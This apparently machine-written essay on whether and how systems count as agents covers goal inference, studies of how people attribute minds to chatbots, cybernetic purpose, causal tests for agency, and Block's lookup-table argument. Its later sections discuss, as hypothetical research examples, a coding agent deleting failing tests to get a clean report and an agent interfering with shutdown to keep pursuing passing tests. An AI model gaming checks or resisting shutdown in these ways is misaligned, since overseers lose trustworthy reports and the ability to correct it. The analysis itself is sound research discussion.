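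Suppose a figure wants to reach either a door or a window, and we think these equally likely. At each step, it has an 80% chance of going left if it wants the door and a 30% chance if it wants the window. After one step to the left, the probability that it wants the door is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. After a second step to the left, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 88%. If a wall blocks the direct route to the door, an efficient agent that wants the door may step away from it, so the same movement can be evidence for different goals in different surroundings.

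The researchers showed people a figure partway through a simple maze and asked which of several marked places it was heading for. The best version of their model gave answers that correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.9. When the figure doubled back, a model in which it could change its goal matched people better than one in which it could not. (Orseau and colleagues' verdict on their triangle depended on the same choice.)

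This is strong evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show that they are right. The calculation also assumes that the figure is an agent. It divides all the probability among possible goals and leaves none for the possibility, which Orseau and colleagues included, that the figure is a device with no goal. Someone who reasons this way will always find some goal more probable than the others, even if the figure is a piece of cardboard.

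### Robots, chatbots and the word "I"

In *Do we adopt the intentional stance toward humanoid robots?*, Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people picture stories about a robot called iCub. In their InStance questionnaire, people moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of what the robot did and one that referred to its beliefs or desires. On average, people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, but they often favoured the mental one.

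Unlike a robot, a chat model has no body, so people cannot watch it reach for an object or move around a barrier. Instead, it produces fluent language, much of it in the first person, which none of the classic experiments included. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person, so people could safely assume an intention behind the words, but that assumption is no longer safe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Montemayor's argument that GPT-3, an early language model, had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals or motivations. Whether or not that is right, developers train these models on text by people, who often write "I think" and "I want", so we should expect a model to produce such phrases even if it has no thoughts or wants. Blandfort and Pawar also found that what models say about themselves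 can be a poor guide to what they do.

People believe only part of what this language suggests. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without expertise in AI to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 4.60 for a group of capacities that included reasoning, knowing and remembering, but only 1.75 for a group that included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will.

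Before answering, most participants had watched a video of less than five minutes. Its three versions, modelled on Dennett's three stances, presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.15 for the group of items that included intentions and beliefs, against 1.62 for everyone else. The effect appeared again with new participants nine months later. The models were the same whichever video people saw, so they can't explain the difference in answers.

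Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave participants the same short exchanges in Chinese, but told 30 of them that a human had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. In one exchange, a person says they ate fried chicken all day and receives the reply "You ate so healthily!" Participants who believed the author was human classed mismatched replies like this one as irony 842 times and as misunderstandings 177 times, compared with 634 and 455 times for the supposed AI. A brain response that researchers link to working out a speaker's non-literal meaning was also weaker for the supposed AI, at 0.35 microvolts compared with 0.62.

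Someone who thinks that AI systems misunderstand people more often than humans do can reasonably suspect a misunderstanding, so this need not be prejudice. But it means that people's judgements depend on their general opinion of AI as well as on the behaviour they see.

People's judgements also depend on who chose what to do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, people rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. They hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI,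 and people consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even for the same action. The stories told people who decided what, so the results don't show whether people could work this out by watching a real system.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

If these impressions were a good guide to AI systems, people should be able to use them to predict accurately what the systems will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people to make economic decisions and then to predict the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when it made the same decisions for a user.

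| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

He and colleagues scored each average prediction from 0, if it matched what people chose, to 1, if it matched what GPT-4o chose. For the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction was 6 points from the human figure and 41 from GPT-4o's, which gives 6 / (6 + 41), or 0.13. All nine decisions that people had also made themselves scored between 0.08 and 0.20. People who gave away more also expected GPT-4o to give away more. Experience with AI tools didn't seem to make predictions more accurate. Another 300 people predicted what other humans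 would choose, and they were much more accurate.

It isn't obvious which desires these people should have attributed to GPT-4o, though they may have just chosen the wrong ones and might have done better after watching it. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 10 tokens and gives the other player 20, whatever the other does. When GPT-4o could give tokens away at the same rate, it gave 64 of its 100, yet it nearly always refused to cooperate in the dilemma. A concern for fairness might explain both choices if GPT-4o expected the other player to defect, but an observer would have to guess that expectation too. The researchers also made GPT-4o answer without any reasoning, and newer models may behave more as people expect.

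In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements from people who estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate these revisions and compared its predictions with the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched the predictions best when mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally. When a user needed to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the best model scored only 0.392. Seeing a capable model succeed can apparently make people too confident about what else it can do.

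Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a likely reason. ChatGPT solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, though they relied on difficulty only about half as much as when predicting another person's performance. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

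In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux varied the cues. Participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so it was best to use the AI only for the harder problems. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and "typed" its answers. The others saw a plain "black box". After 60 rounds, 73% of those with the black box chose the best arrangement, compared with 55% of those with the humanlike version. In this experiment, humanlike cues made people worse at predicting the system, though with 117 participants the size of the effect is uncertain.

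These last three studies are about predicting whether a model will get an answer right, not what it wants, so they don't directly test belief-desire prediction. But they show that people often predict what an AI system will do by imagining a person in its place, and that this can mislead them even after they have watched the system work.

### What follows for interpretivism

Interpretivists count something as an agent only if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour. A strong impression of agency is not enough, although critics sometimes treat interpretivism as the view that it is. In the experiments, the darts that seemed to hunt the disc were not hunting it, because anyone who predicted that they would close in would have been wrong. The wolf was chasing the sheep, although nobody noticed, because its movements depended on where the sheep went. Interpretivists, like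 realists, can therefore say that people are wrong about which things are agents.

This also means that people's poor predictions don't show that language models lack beliefs or goals. There may be a pattern that people miss because they expect a human one. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence of this for beliefs. They fitted their belief-based formula to two kinds of question or two subject areas, then tested it on a third. With less information about the particular setting, its predictions stayed accurate for the more capable models but became significantly less accurate for weaker ones. An interpretivist should give this result more weight than how lifelike the models sound.

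Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that anyone can safely generalise from a neural network's past behaviour. Worden imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking them up in a huge table of unknown origin. It might pass 120 tests and fail the next, because we have no theory of the table simpler than the table itself. Worden thinks the same is true of a network's billions of weights. But this overlooks simpler descriptions of what the network does, such as the one Smolin and Wilder tested in new subject areas. Their success falls well short of the guarantee Worden wants for safety, since predictions can be accurate on average and still fail in a dangerous case. An interpretivist doesn't need a guarantee, though, and we don't have one for people either.

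### Agency as something people grant one another

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to look for agency in the system at all. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular social settings, rather than a property an individual has more or less of, and that it is connected to holding each other accountable. They draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who ask when people start to treat AI systems as agents, rather than what agency "really" is. Timaite and Castelle also draw on anthropology. In some languages, including Samoan, the grammar can mark who performed an action, which gives researchers evidence of whom speakers regard as agents.

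This approach fits some of the evidence well. Carro and Lagnado's participants were deciding whom to blame, and their answers depended on the roles of everyone in the story. The approach also draws attention to who benefits when people see AI models as agents. Timaite and Castelle warn that if companies persuade the public that their models are agents, people may blame the models for harm instead of the companies.

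People can attribute agency by mistake, which is a problem for the view that being an agent just is being treated as one. On this view, Heider and Simmel's large triangle was an agent for nearly everyone who watched the film, and a five-minute video can make a language model slightly more of an agent. Yet a viewer who learned that the triangle was cardboard would probably say that it had never wanted anything, not that it had just stopped being an agent. The warning about companies raises a similar problem. If a company's campaign convinced the public that its models were agents, then on this view the public would be right. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the harm lies in letting the company escape responsibility, whether or not anyone believes something false.

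They could also say that agency depends on a community's standards rather than on each person's impression, much as checkmate depends on the rules of chess. If a community counts something as an agent only when it can keep commitments and change its conduct when criticised, a user could be wrong to think that a chatbot is an agent, but only because its agency now depends partly on what it can do. This view also separates agency from blame more than Timaite and Castelle might like, since a community could decide that a chatbot is an agent and still hold the company responsible for the chatbot's actions, as many legal systems hold employers responsible for what their staff do.

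## Feedback and counterfactual adaptation as tests of purpose

A triangle in a film won't go round an obstacle put in its way, but a homing torpedo will turn when its target turns. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that this kind of correction makes a machine's behaviour purposeful. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea came out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

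### Purpose as feedback from a goal

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, without considering how the object works inside:

1. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy, as a torpedo does, and *passive* if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone.
2. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. The goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, such as the torpedo hitting a ship.
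3. Purposeful behaviour involves *feedback* if signals from the goal adjust it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim, so its strike is purposeful but has no feedback.
4. Behaviour with feedback is *predictive* if the object aims at where its target will be. A cat heads for the place that a running mouse is about to reach, while an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to.

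The feedback has to be negative, meaning that it reduces the error. Suppose a torpedo is 10 degrees off course and at each step turns back by k times the error, so that an error of e becomes (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If k is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots to 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the original side, and it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure to what happens when patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water and the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

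This account doesn't require the future to affect the past, because the torpedo responds to where the ship is now and not to the later explosion.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo intrinsically purposeful. A clock is not, although its designer had a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards a final condition. This makes purpose look like a fact about the machine, but they define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to leave the decision to the observer. They admit that the phrase is vague but defend the concept by pointing out that people who take a drink choose to drink, not which muscles to contract, and they call this a physiological fact. This is an odd defence, because their method sets aside what happens inside the object. They have a better one for machines, since anyone can check whether signals from the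 target change the torpedo's course.

### Missing mice and marbles in bowls

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This is true but matters little, because a still object supplies no energy and so can't count as purposeful. Taylor also objected to the claim that a system may reach a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay.

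A more serious problem is that the goal may not exist. Someone who sails to find the fountain of youth has a purpose, but no signals from the fountain can guide the ship.

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed accounts that look beyond a single pursuit. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the approach in two conditions:

- *Plasticity*: the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
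- *Persistence*: when something disturbs the system, within certain limits, the system compensates and stays on course for the outcome.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives the example of mammals, whose blood stays at about 90% water. If an animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood.

These conditions work best when we have often seen a system succeed. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. Tugby shows how hard it is to define the cat's waiting for a mouse by saying that it would chase one if one came out. Suppose the cat's owner would bring out some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, but it is still waiting for one now. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't waiting for cream.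 Adding "provided nothing interferes" makes the claim trivial if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching a mouse, because even a lectern would catch a mouse if nothing stopped it.

Tugby suggests that a goal may be a real property of a system, and that facts about what the system would do are symptoms of it. On that view, these facts are good evidence of a goal, but they don't define it.

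Plasticity and persistence also admit too many systems. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there when nudged. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the forces that disturb a system be independent of those that restore it, except where the system's own structure connects them. For example, a governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed only while it is attached to the engine. Bedau replies that the marble also passes this test, because it returns to the bottom only while the bowl is intact. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help either, because a steel pendulum with a magnet under it has two.

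If the marble had no goal because nobody cares where it ends up, then species that nobody has discovered would have no goals either, which Bedau finds implausible. He attributes the difficulty to defining goals without mentioning value. The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics on related grounds, arguing that only living things, which have needs, have purposes of their own. Dennett answers more simply that "it rolls downhill" predicts the marble's motion just as well as attributing a goal to it would.

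More recent accounts require more than compensation. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* also requires that a system start an action in relation to a goal, and stop because it has registered success or given up. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl does not meet this requirement, because it stops without registering anything.

### Changing what an action does

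Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose testing for agency by changing the effects of a system's actions, rather than by nudging the system or moving its target. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices considers only what a system actually does, so Kenton and colleagues think it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

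The marble seems to fail this test too. If we tilt the bowl so that rolling downhill takes the marble away from its usual resting place, it still rolls downhill.

Kenton and colleagues make the test precise by distinguishing *object-level variables*, which describe what happens on one occasion, from *mechanism variables*, which describe how each object-level variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares and goes left or right without knowing which side the cheese is on this time.

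| Object-level variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse chooses to go | The mouse's policy |
| Where the mouse ends up | The probability p that it goes where it chose and doesn't slip the other way |
| Whether it gets the cheese | The probability q that the cheese is on the right |

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kenton and colleagues start with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, which gives 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. The best choice changes with p and q:

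| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse has no chance to adapt. That is an intervention on an object-level variable. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left for many trials, the mouse can learn to go left. That is an intervention on a mechanism, and the method relies on such interventions to find out what the mouse is doing and why:

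1. **Find out which mechanisms respond to which.** Vary one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one changes. The mouse's policy responds to both p and q, but the ice doesn't become more slippery because the cheese has moved.
2. **Find the decisions.** Remove the effects of the mouse's choice, for example by tossing a coin to decide where it ends up. If its policy now stops responding to q, it was responding because of what the choice could achieve. The choice is therefore a decision.
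3. **Find the utilities.** Remove the effects of the mouse's position by handing out cheese at random wherever it ends up. The policy then stops responding to p, so the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, yet the policy responds to q, so the cheese is the utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. Among other things, every agent must choose the best policy in every situation the experimenter creates, and must be able to find out about the changes. Real animals and AI systems will often violate these assumptions. For example, a mouse that never noticed that the cheese had moved would look as unresponsive as the rock.

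The method could help show whether the coding agent that deletes a failing test is pursuing a working program or just a report with no failures. Researchers could change the scoring so that deleted tests count as failures, and see whether the agent stops deleting them. They could then repeat the experiment after convincing the agent that nobody will read the report and that it affects nothing else. If the agent still adapts to the scoring, it seems to pursue a clean report for its own sake.

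However, telling a language model about a change may also alter what it is trying to do, just as the salmon distracts the cat. Smith and colleagues found that a sentence in the prompt could change which model Gemini took itself to be. Telling a model that nobody will read the report could likewise make it treat the task as an exercise. Researchers would therefore need to convey the same facts in several ways.

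### Thermostats, frozen networks and prompts

Suppose someone replaces the heater in a cold room with a cooler that uses the same switch. The thermostat turns the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent. By the same reasoning, neither is a homing torpedo, which would steer away from the ship if someone reversed the connections to its rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues chose the torpedo as an example of intrinsic purpose, but it fails the newer test.

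Some machines can adapt, at least within a certain range, when the effects of their actions change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes robotic grippers that adjust their policy when part of the gripper becomes less responsive to commands.

The gridworld policy is more like the thermostat. Its training has finished and its weights are frozen. If we swap the controls for left and right, a network that used to walk right to reach a marked square will walk left until it hits a wall, then keep making the same move. If we retrain it with the controls swapped, it will learn to reach the square again. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that the learnt policy is generally not an agent, but that the training process is. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however, gave a high goal-directedness score to the best policy in their cliff experiment, which was also fixed, because the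 goal predicted its moves so well.

A system can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen. If a chess program reads the rules from a file and someone changes how knights move, its search will find different moves, even though its code stays the same throughout the game.

A language model can also adapt without any change to its weights. Suppose the command that a coding agent uses to save files starts deleting them. If the model reads a warning in its prompt or sees that a file has vanished, it may switch to another command. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn a lot from human text in pretraining.

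A model can recover from an error without adapting to it. The small models that repaired robot programs did about as well with feedback from other episodes as with feedback on their own failures. A fair test would compare agents given evidence of the changed command with agents given an irrelevant error message. If agents adapt to the feedback, only those given the evidence should switch commands more often than before.

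Whether an agent's policy changes when it switches commands depends on how we describe the policy. The policy π(a | h) covers every possible history h, including those in which a file vanishes, so we can say that it stayed fixed and the agent reached a different part of it. We could instead say that the agent had one policy for saving files before the warning and adopted another afterwards. Abel and colleagues make the same point about any rule that maps inputs to actions. Such a rule adapts if every change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

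A reader commenting on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* argues that there is no clear boundary between object-level and mechanism variables. A single event can change a person's whole policy, for example, so treating policies as fixed within a trial may be a mistake. This is a difficulty for the formal method, because someone has to label the variables before it starts. It matters less for comparing systems, because whichever labels we choose, the coding agent can find another way to save the file, while the gridworld policy keeps walking into the wall.

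### Whether retraining counts as adapting

The verdict on several systems depends on whether we include the process that created them:

| System | Change | Does the existing system adapt? | Would its creation process have adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes, if the designers knew |
| Frozen gridworld policy | Left and right are swapped | Generally no | Yes, if training used the new controls |
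| Language-model agent | A command has a new effect | Often, given evidence of the change | Yes, if training covered the new effect |

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The training process, unlike the weights alone, explains why the gridworld policy walks right. Walking right led to reward in training, and if walking left had led to reward instead, the network would walk left.

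Including the process can also reveal influences that developers didn't intend. Some researchers worried that a system recommending articles or videos might push people towards extreme opinions, because people who hold them click more predictably. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which seemed to remove any incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations affected people. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would differ, and so would the system's policy. By this criterion, the system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

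On the other hand, including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A doorstop is the right thickness because its designer would have made it thicker for a wider gap. The doorstop and designer together adapt, but the designer was already an agent, so this doesn't show whether the doorstop is one. A training process is a better candidate, since no person works out the network's moves. Even so, the reader who commented on *Discovering Agents* notes that most people think of an agent as a physical system, not as a system plus its history.

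Tugby explains that accounts like those of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has here and now, so a system that came about by accident could have it. Suppose two gridworld networks have identical weights, but one was trained and the other got its weights by random chance. They will make the same moves in every maze and fail in the same way if we swap the controls. If training affects whether the first network is an agent, nothing that network does from now on can reveal it.

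This seems a good reason to separate two questions. Someone who wants to know what a frozen network will do tomorrow should test that network, while someone who wants to know what its successors will do should test the training process. The distinction is less clear if developers retrain a system every night on the day's results, because the system people use then adapts with a delay of a day. MacDermott and colleagues accept that adaptation happens on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, which would be more informative than a yes or no.

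### How objective is the test?

Whether a thermostat would adapt to a changed heater doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and we can find out by changing the heater. The test is therefore at least as objective as the finding that a car would skid on ice. But its results depend on which variables an observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Someone makes the thermometer from the blueprint, and it then gives a correct or incorrect reading.

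| Variables in the model | What the method calls a decision | What it calls a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The same thermometer is a means in one model, a decision in another and a goal in the third, and all three models are reasonable descriptions of one project. Observers who choose the same variables should get the same answer, but Kenton and colleagues add that a coarser or finer choice of variables may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden. Abel and colleagues use this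 dependence on the choice of variables to argue that agency itself is relative to a frame of reference.

The sprinkler example shows that some choices of variables are worse than others. If a model leaves out everything else the man in the garden can do, the test fails to identify him as an agent. An observer can reduce the risk of missing an agent by adding variables and repeating the test, though no finite list will include everything a system might affect.

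Both interpretivists and realists can accept the test. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an elaboration of Dennett's intentional stance or as an alternative to it. An interpretivist can say that attributing beliefs and desires to a system already involves predicting that it will act differently when it learns that its actions have different effects. The test checks that prediction in situations where a habit would fail. A realist can say that a system passes because of something inside it, such as a model of what its actions cause. *Active Inference* (2026) ties adaptivity to such a world model.

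But a gigantic lookup table would pass without any such model if it had entries for histories in which a command stops working.

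## Whether agency requires the right internal mechanism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a lookup table that can hold a conversation. He uses it to argue that nothing a system does, or would do, is enough to make it intelligent, meaning able to think or reason at all. The same argument applies to agency, and it is the best-known reason to believe that an agent must have the right internal mechanism.

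### A conversation from a table

Block's machine takes part in a typed conversation that lasts an hour. A typist can produce only a finite number of sequences of sentences in that time. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who go through all of them and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works like this:

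1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine's replies make sense whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of the pun and stored it.

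Block extends the idea to robots. If a robot's sensors can register only a limited amount of detail, there is a finite number of input sequences it could receive in a lifetime, so a table could list a suitable action for each. We can then argue against interpretivism:

1. A robot controlled by such a table could behave, in every situation it might meet, exactly as an agent would.
2. The robot would not be an agent, because it only matches its inputs against a list.
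3. So behaving as an agent would in every situation is not enough to make something an agent.

To support the second premise, Block tells a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. We stop thinking that Jones is a genius when we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The table's replies also come from other people, but Block thinks it is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He would think the same if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He accepts that Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be intelligent, so his argument rules out one kind of mechanism without requiring an agent to work like a human being.

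### How big the table would be

Block estimates that an hour's conversation allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows for longer messages and estimates that the table would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branching points.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a table could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. A store of N bits can cover at most

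t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Even a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space vastly smaller than an atom), would last only 37 seconds. Making it ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. With a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would last less than 6 seconds.

If Gemma 3 27B stores each of its 27 billion weights in 16 bits, then by the same formula its file could hold a table for just over two seconds of conversation. So a chat model that talks sensibly for an hour is not looking up whole conversations. It might still combine many smaller tables and tricks. Block suggests that such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention in a long test.

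Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That seems right if interpretivism is a claim about what agency *is*, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The mere possibility of such a machine matters much less if we want to know whether a particular machine is an agent. Shieber argues that a behavioural test can show that a machine meets the extra internal conditions critics demand. If a machine of ordinary size gives sensible answers for long enough, we can rule out a lookup table without examining the machine's insides.

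### Beyond the last entry

Another reply is that the table doesn't have the same dispositions as a person. A table made for an hour's conversation contains nothing for the sixty-first minute, whereas Aunt Bertha could keep talking. Block answers that people have limits too, since none of us could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His critic could say that we would pass if we had unlimited memory and never died or got bored. But this requires distinguishing a person's language abilities from their memory and motivation, which means making claims about their internal mechanisms.

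Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. This excludes the lookup table. Block points out that it is a condition on how the system works inside, so Dennett had accepted a minimal version of the view Block was defending. An interpretivist who adopts this condition can no longer judge a system by its behaviour alone.

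McDermott instead questions whether the table lacks a mind. He imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's thinking. An automatic tool could, in principle, convert this program into a table of everything it would say in an hour. McDermott considers the table an optimised version of the program, so he concludes that anyone who would attribute beliefs to the program should also attribute them to the table.

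This makes Block's second premise less obvious, but a realist can still defend it. If someone converted a chess program into a table of moves, all the comparing of moves would have happened before the game began. A realist who thinks an agent must compare its options when it acts can count the program as an agent but not the table.

### What a better thermostat would need

Dennett also argues that, in practice, a system needs a complicated interior to behave like an agent. He again uses the example of a thermostat that has eyes, knows some geography and has the job of buying fuel. He imagines that it can recognise shivering people and work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold.

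A general visual system would already make the device much more complicated inside. The state that we interpret as "the room is cold" might now result from detecting that people are shivering or from information about the date, and it might lead the device to turn on the boiler or order fuel. If someone moved the device to a different building, it would detect the change and adjust its internal state. Dennett says that the device then contains a representation of its surroundings, at least implicitly, in how it is organised. He thinks there is no point at which it suddenly acquires representations, because even the simple thermostat has a very undemanding one.

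A table would soon become impractical. If the device had ten sensors with ten possible readings each, the table would need ten billion entries for a single moment. An eleventh sensor would multiply that by ten, and taking account of earlier readings would multiply it again. Brains are finite and fast, and they keep learning new words and skills, so Dennett infers that they must use a compact, extendable system of representation. He thinks some version of Fodor's language of thought will probably prove correct, mainly because nobody has thought of a detailed alternative.

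Dennett therefore expects any real machine that behaves like a person to have a rich interior, because it has to be able to do so much. Block is less sure, because he thinks a version of his table that could converse like a person may be physically possible. He thinks the right kind of interior is part of what makes a machine intelligent, whether or not the behaviour requires it. Block admits that he can't say much about what that "richness" consists of. He also doubts that all unintelligent imitators share one kind of mechanism they could be identified by. For example, he suspects that a computer that imitated you by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be thinking, even though its processing would be complex.

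### Predicting what nobody has observed

AI safety researchers have debated a different argument for looking inside. Suppose a coding agent has completed a thousand tasks, and we can predict its behaviour very well by assuming it wants the tests to pass. An agent that wants this has a reason to interfere if someone is about to shut it down while a test is still failing. But none of the thousand tasks involved a shutdown, and other explanations fit the agent's behaviour on them equally well. It may want to make the tests pass only by editing code, or it may just have learned a large set of responses to error messages.

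The critic's argument has three steps:

1. An interpretivist calls the system an agent because attributing goals to it has predicted its behaviour so far.
2. Success so far doesn't by itself justify predictions about a very different situation.
3. So calling the system an agent, in this sense, gives us no reason to expect it to pursue its goal in that situation. We need some other reason, such as knowledge of its mechanism, of what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce, or of how similar systems have behaved.

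This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that an AI system is dangerous because it is an agent, but by "agent" means only that the intentional stance has predicted its behavior so far. Many arguments about catastrophic risk depend on the system continuing to pursue its goal in situations that nobody has observed.

An interpretivist can reply that a system is an agent only if attributing desires to it keeps predicting its behavior in new situations. The coding agent then really wants the tests to pass only if that desire also predicts how it would respond to a shutdown. This is a better definition, but to judge whether the agent meets it, we still need evidence about why the predictions succeed. If the agent represents passing tests as an outcome and searches for actions that lead to it, we should worry more about how it would respond to a shutdown than if it has learned separate responses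 to separate errors.

So the argument gives interpretivists a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a mechanism is part of what agency is. Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because a search that works well on software may fail when the agent has to reason about people. We would have to test that too.

### What realists ask for

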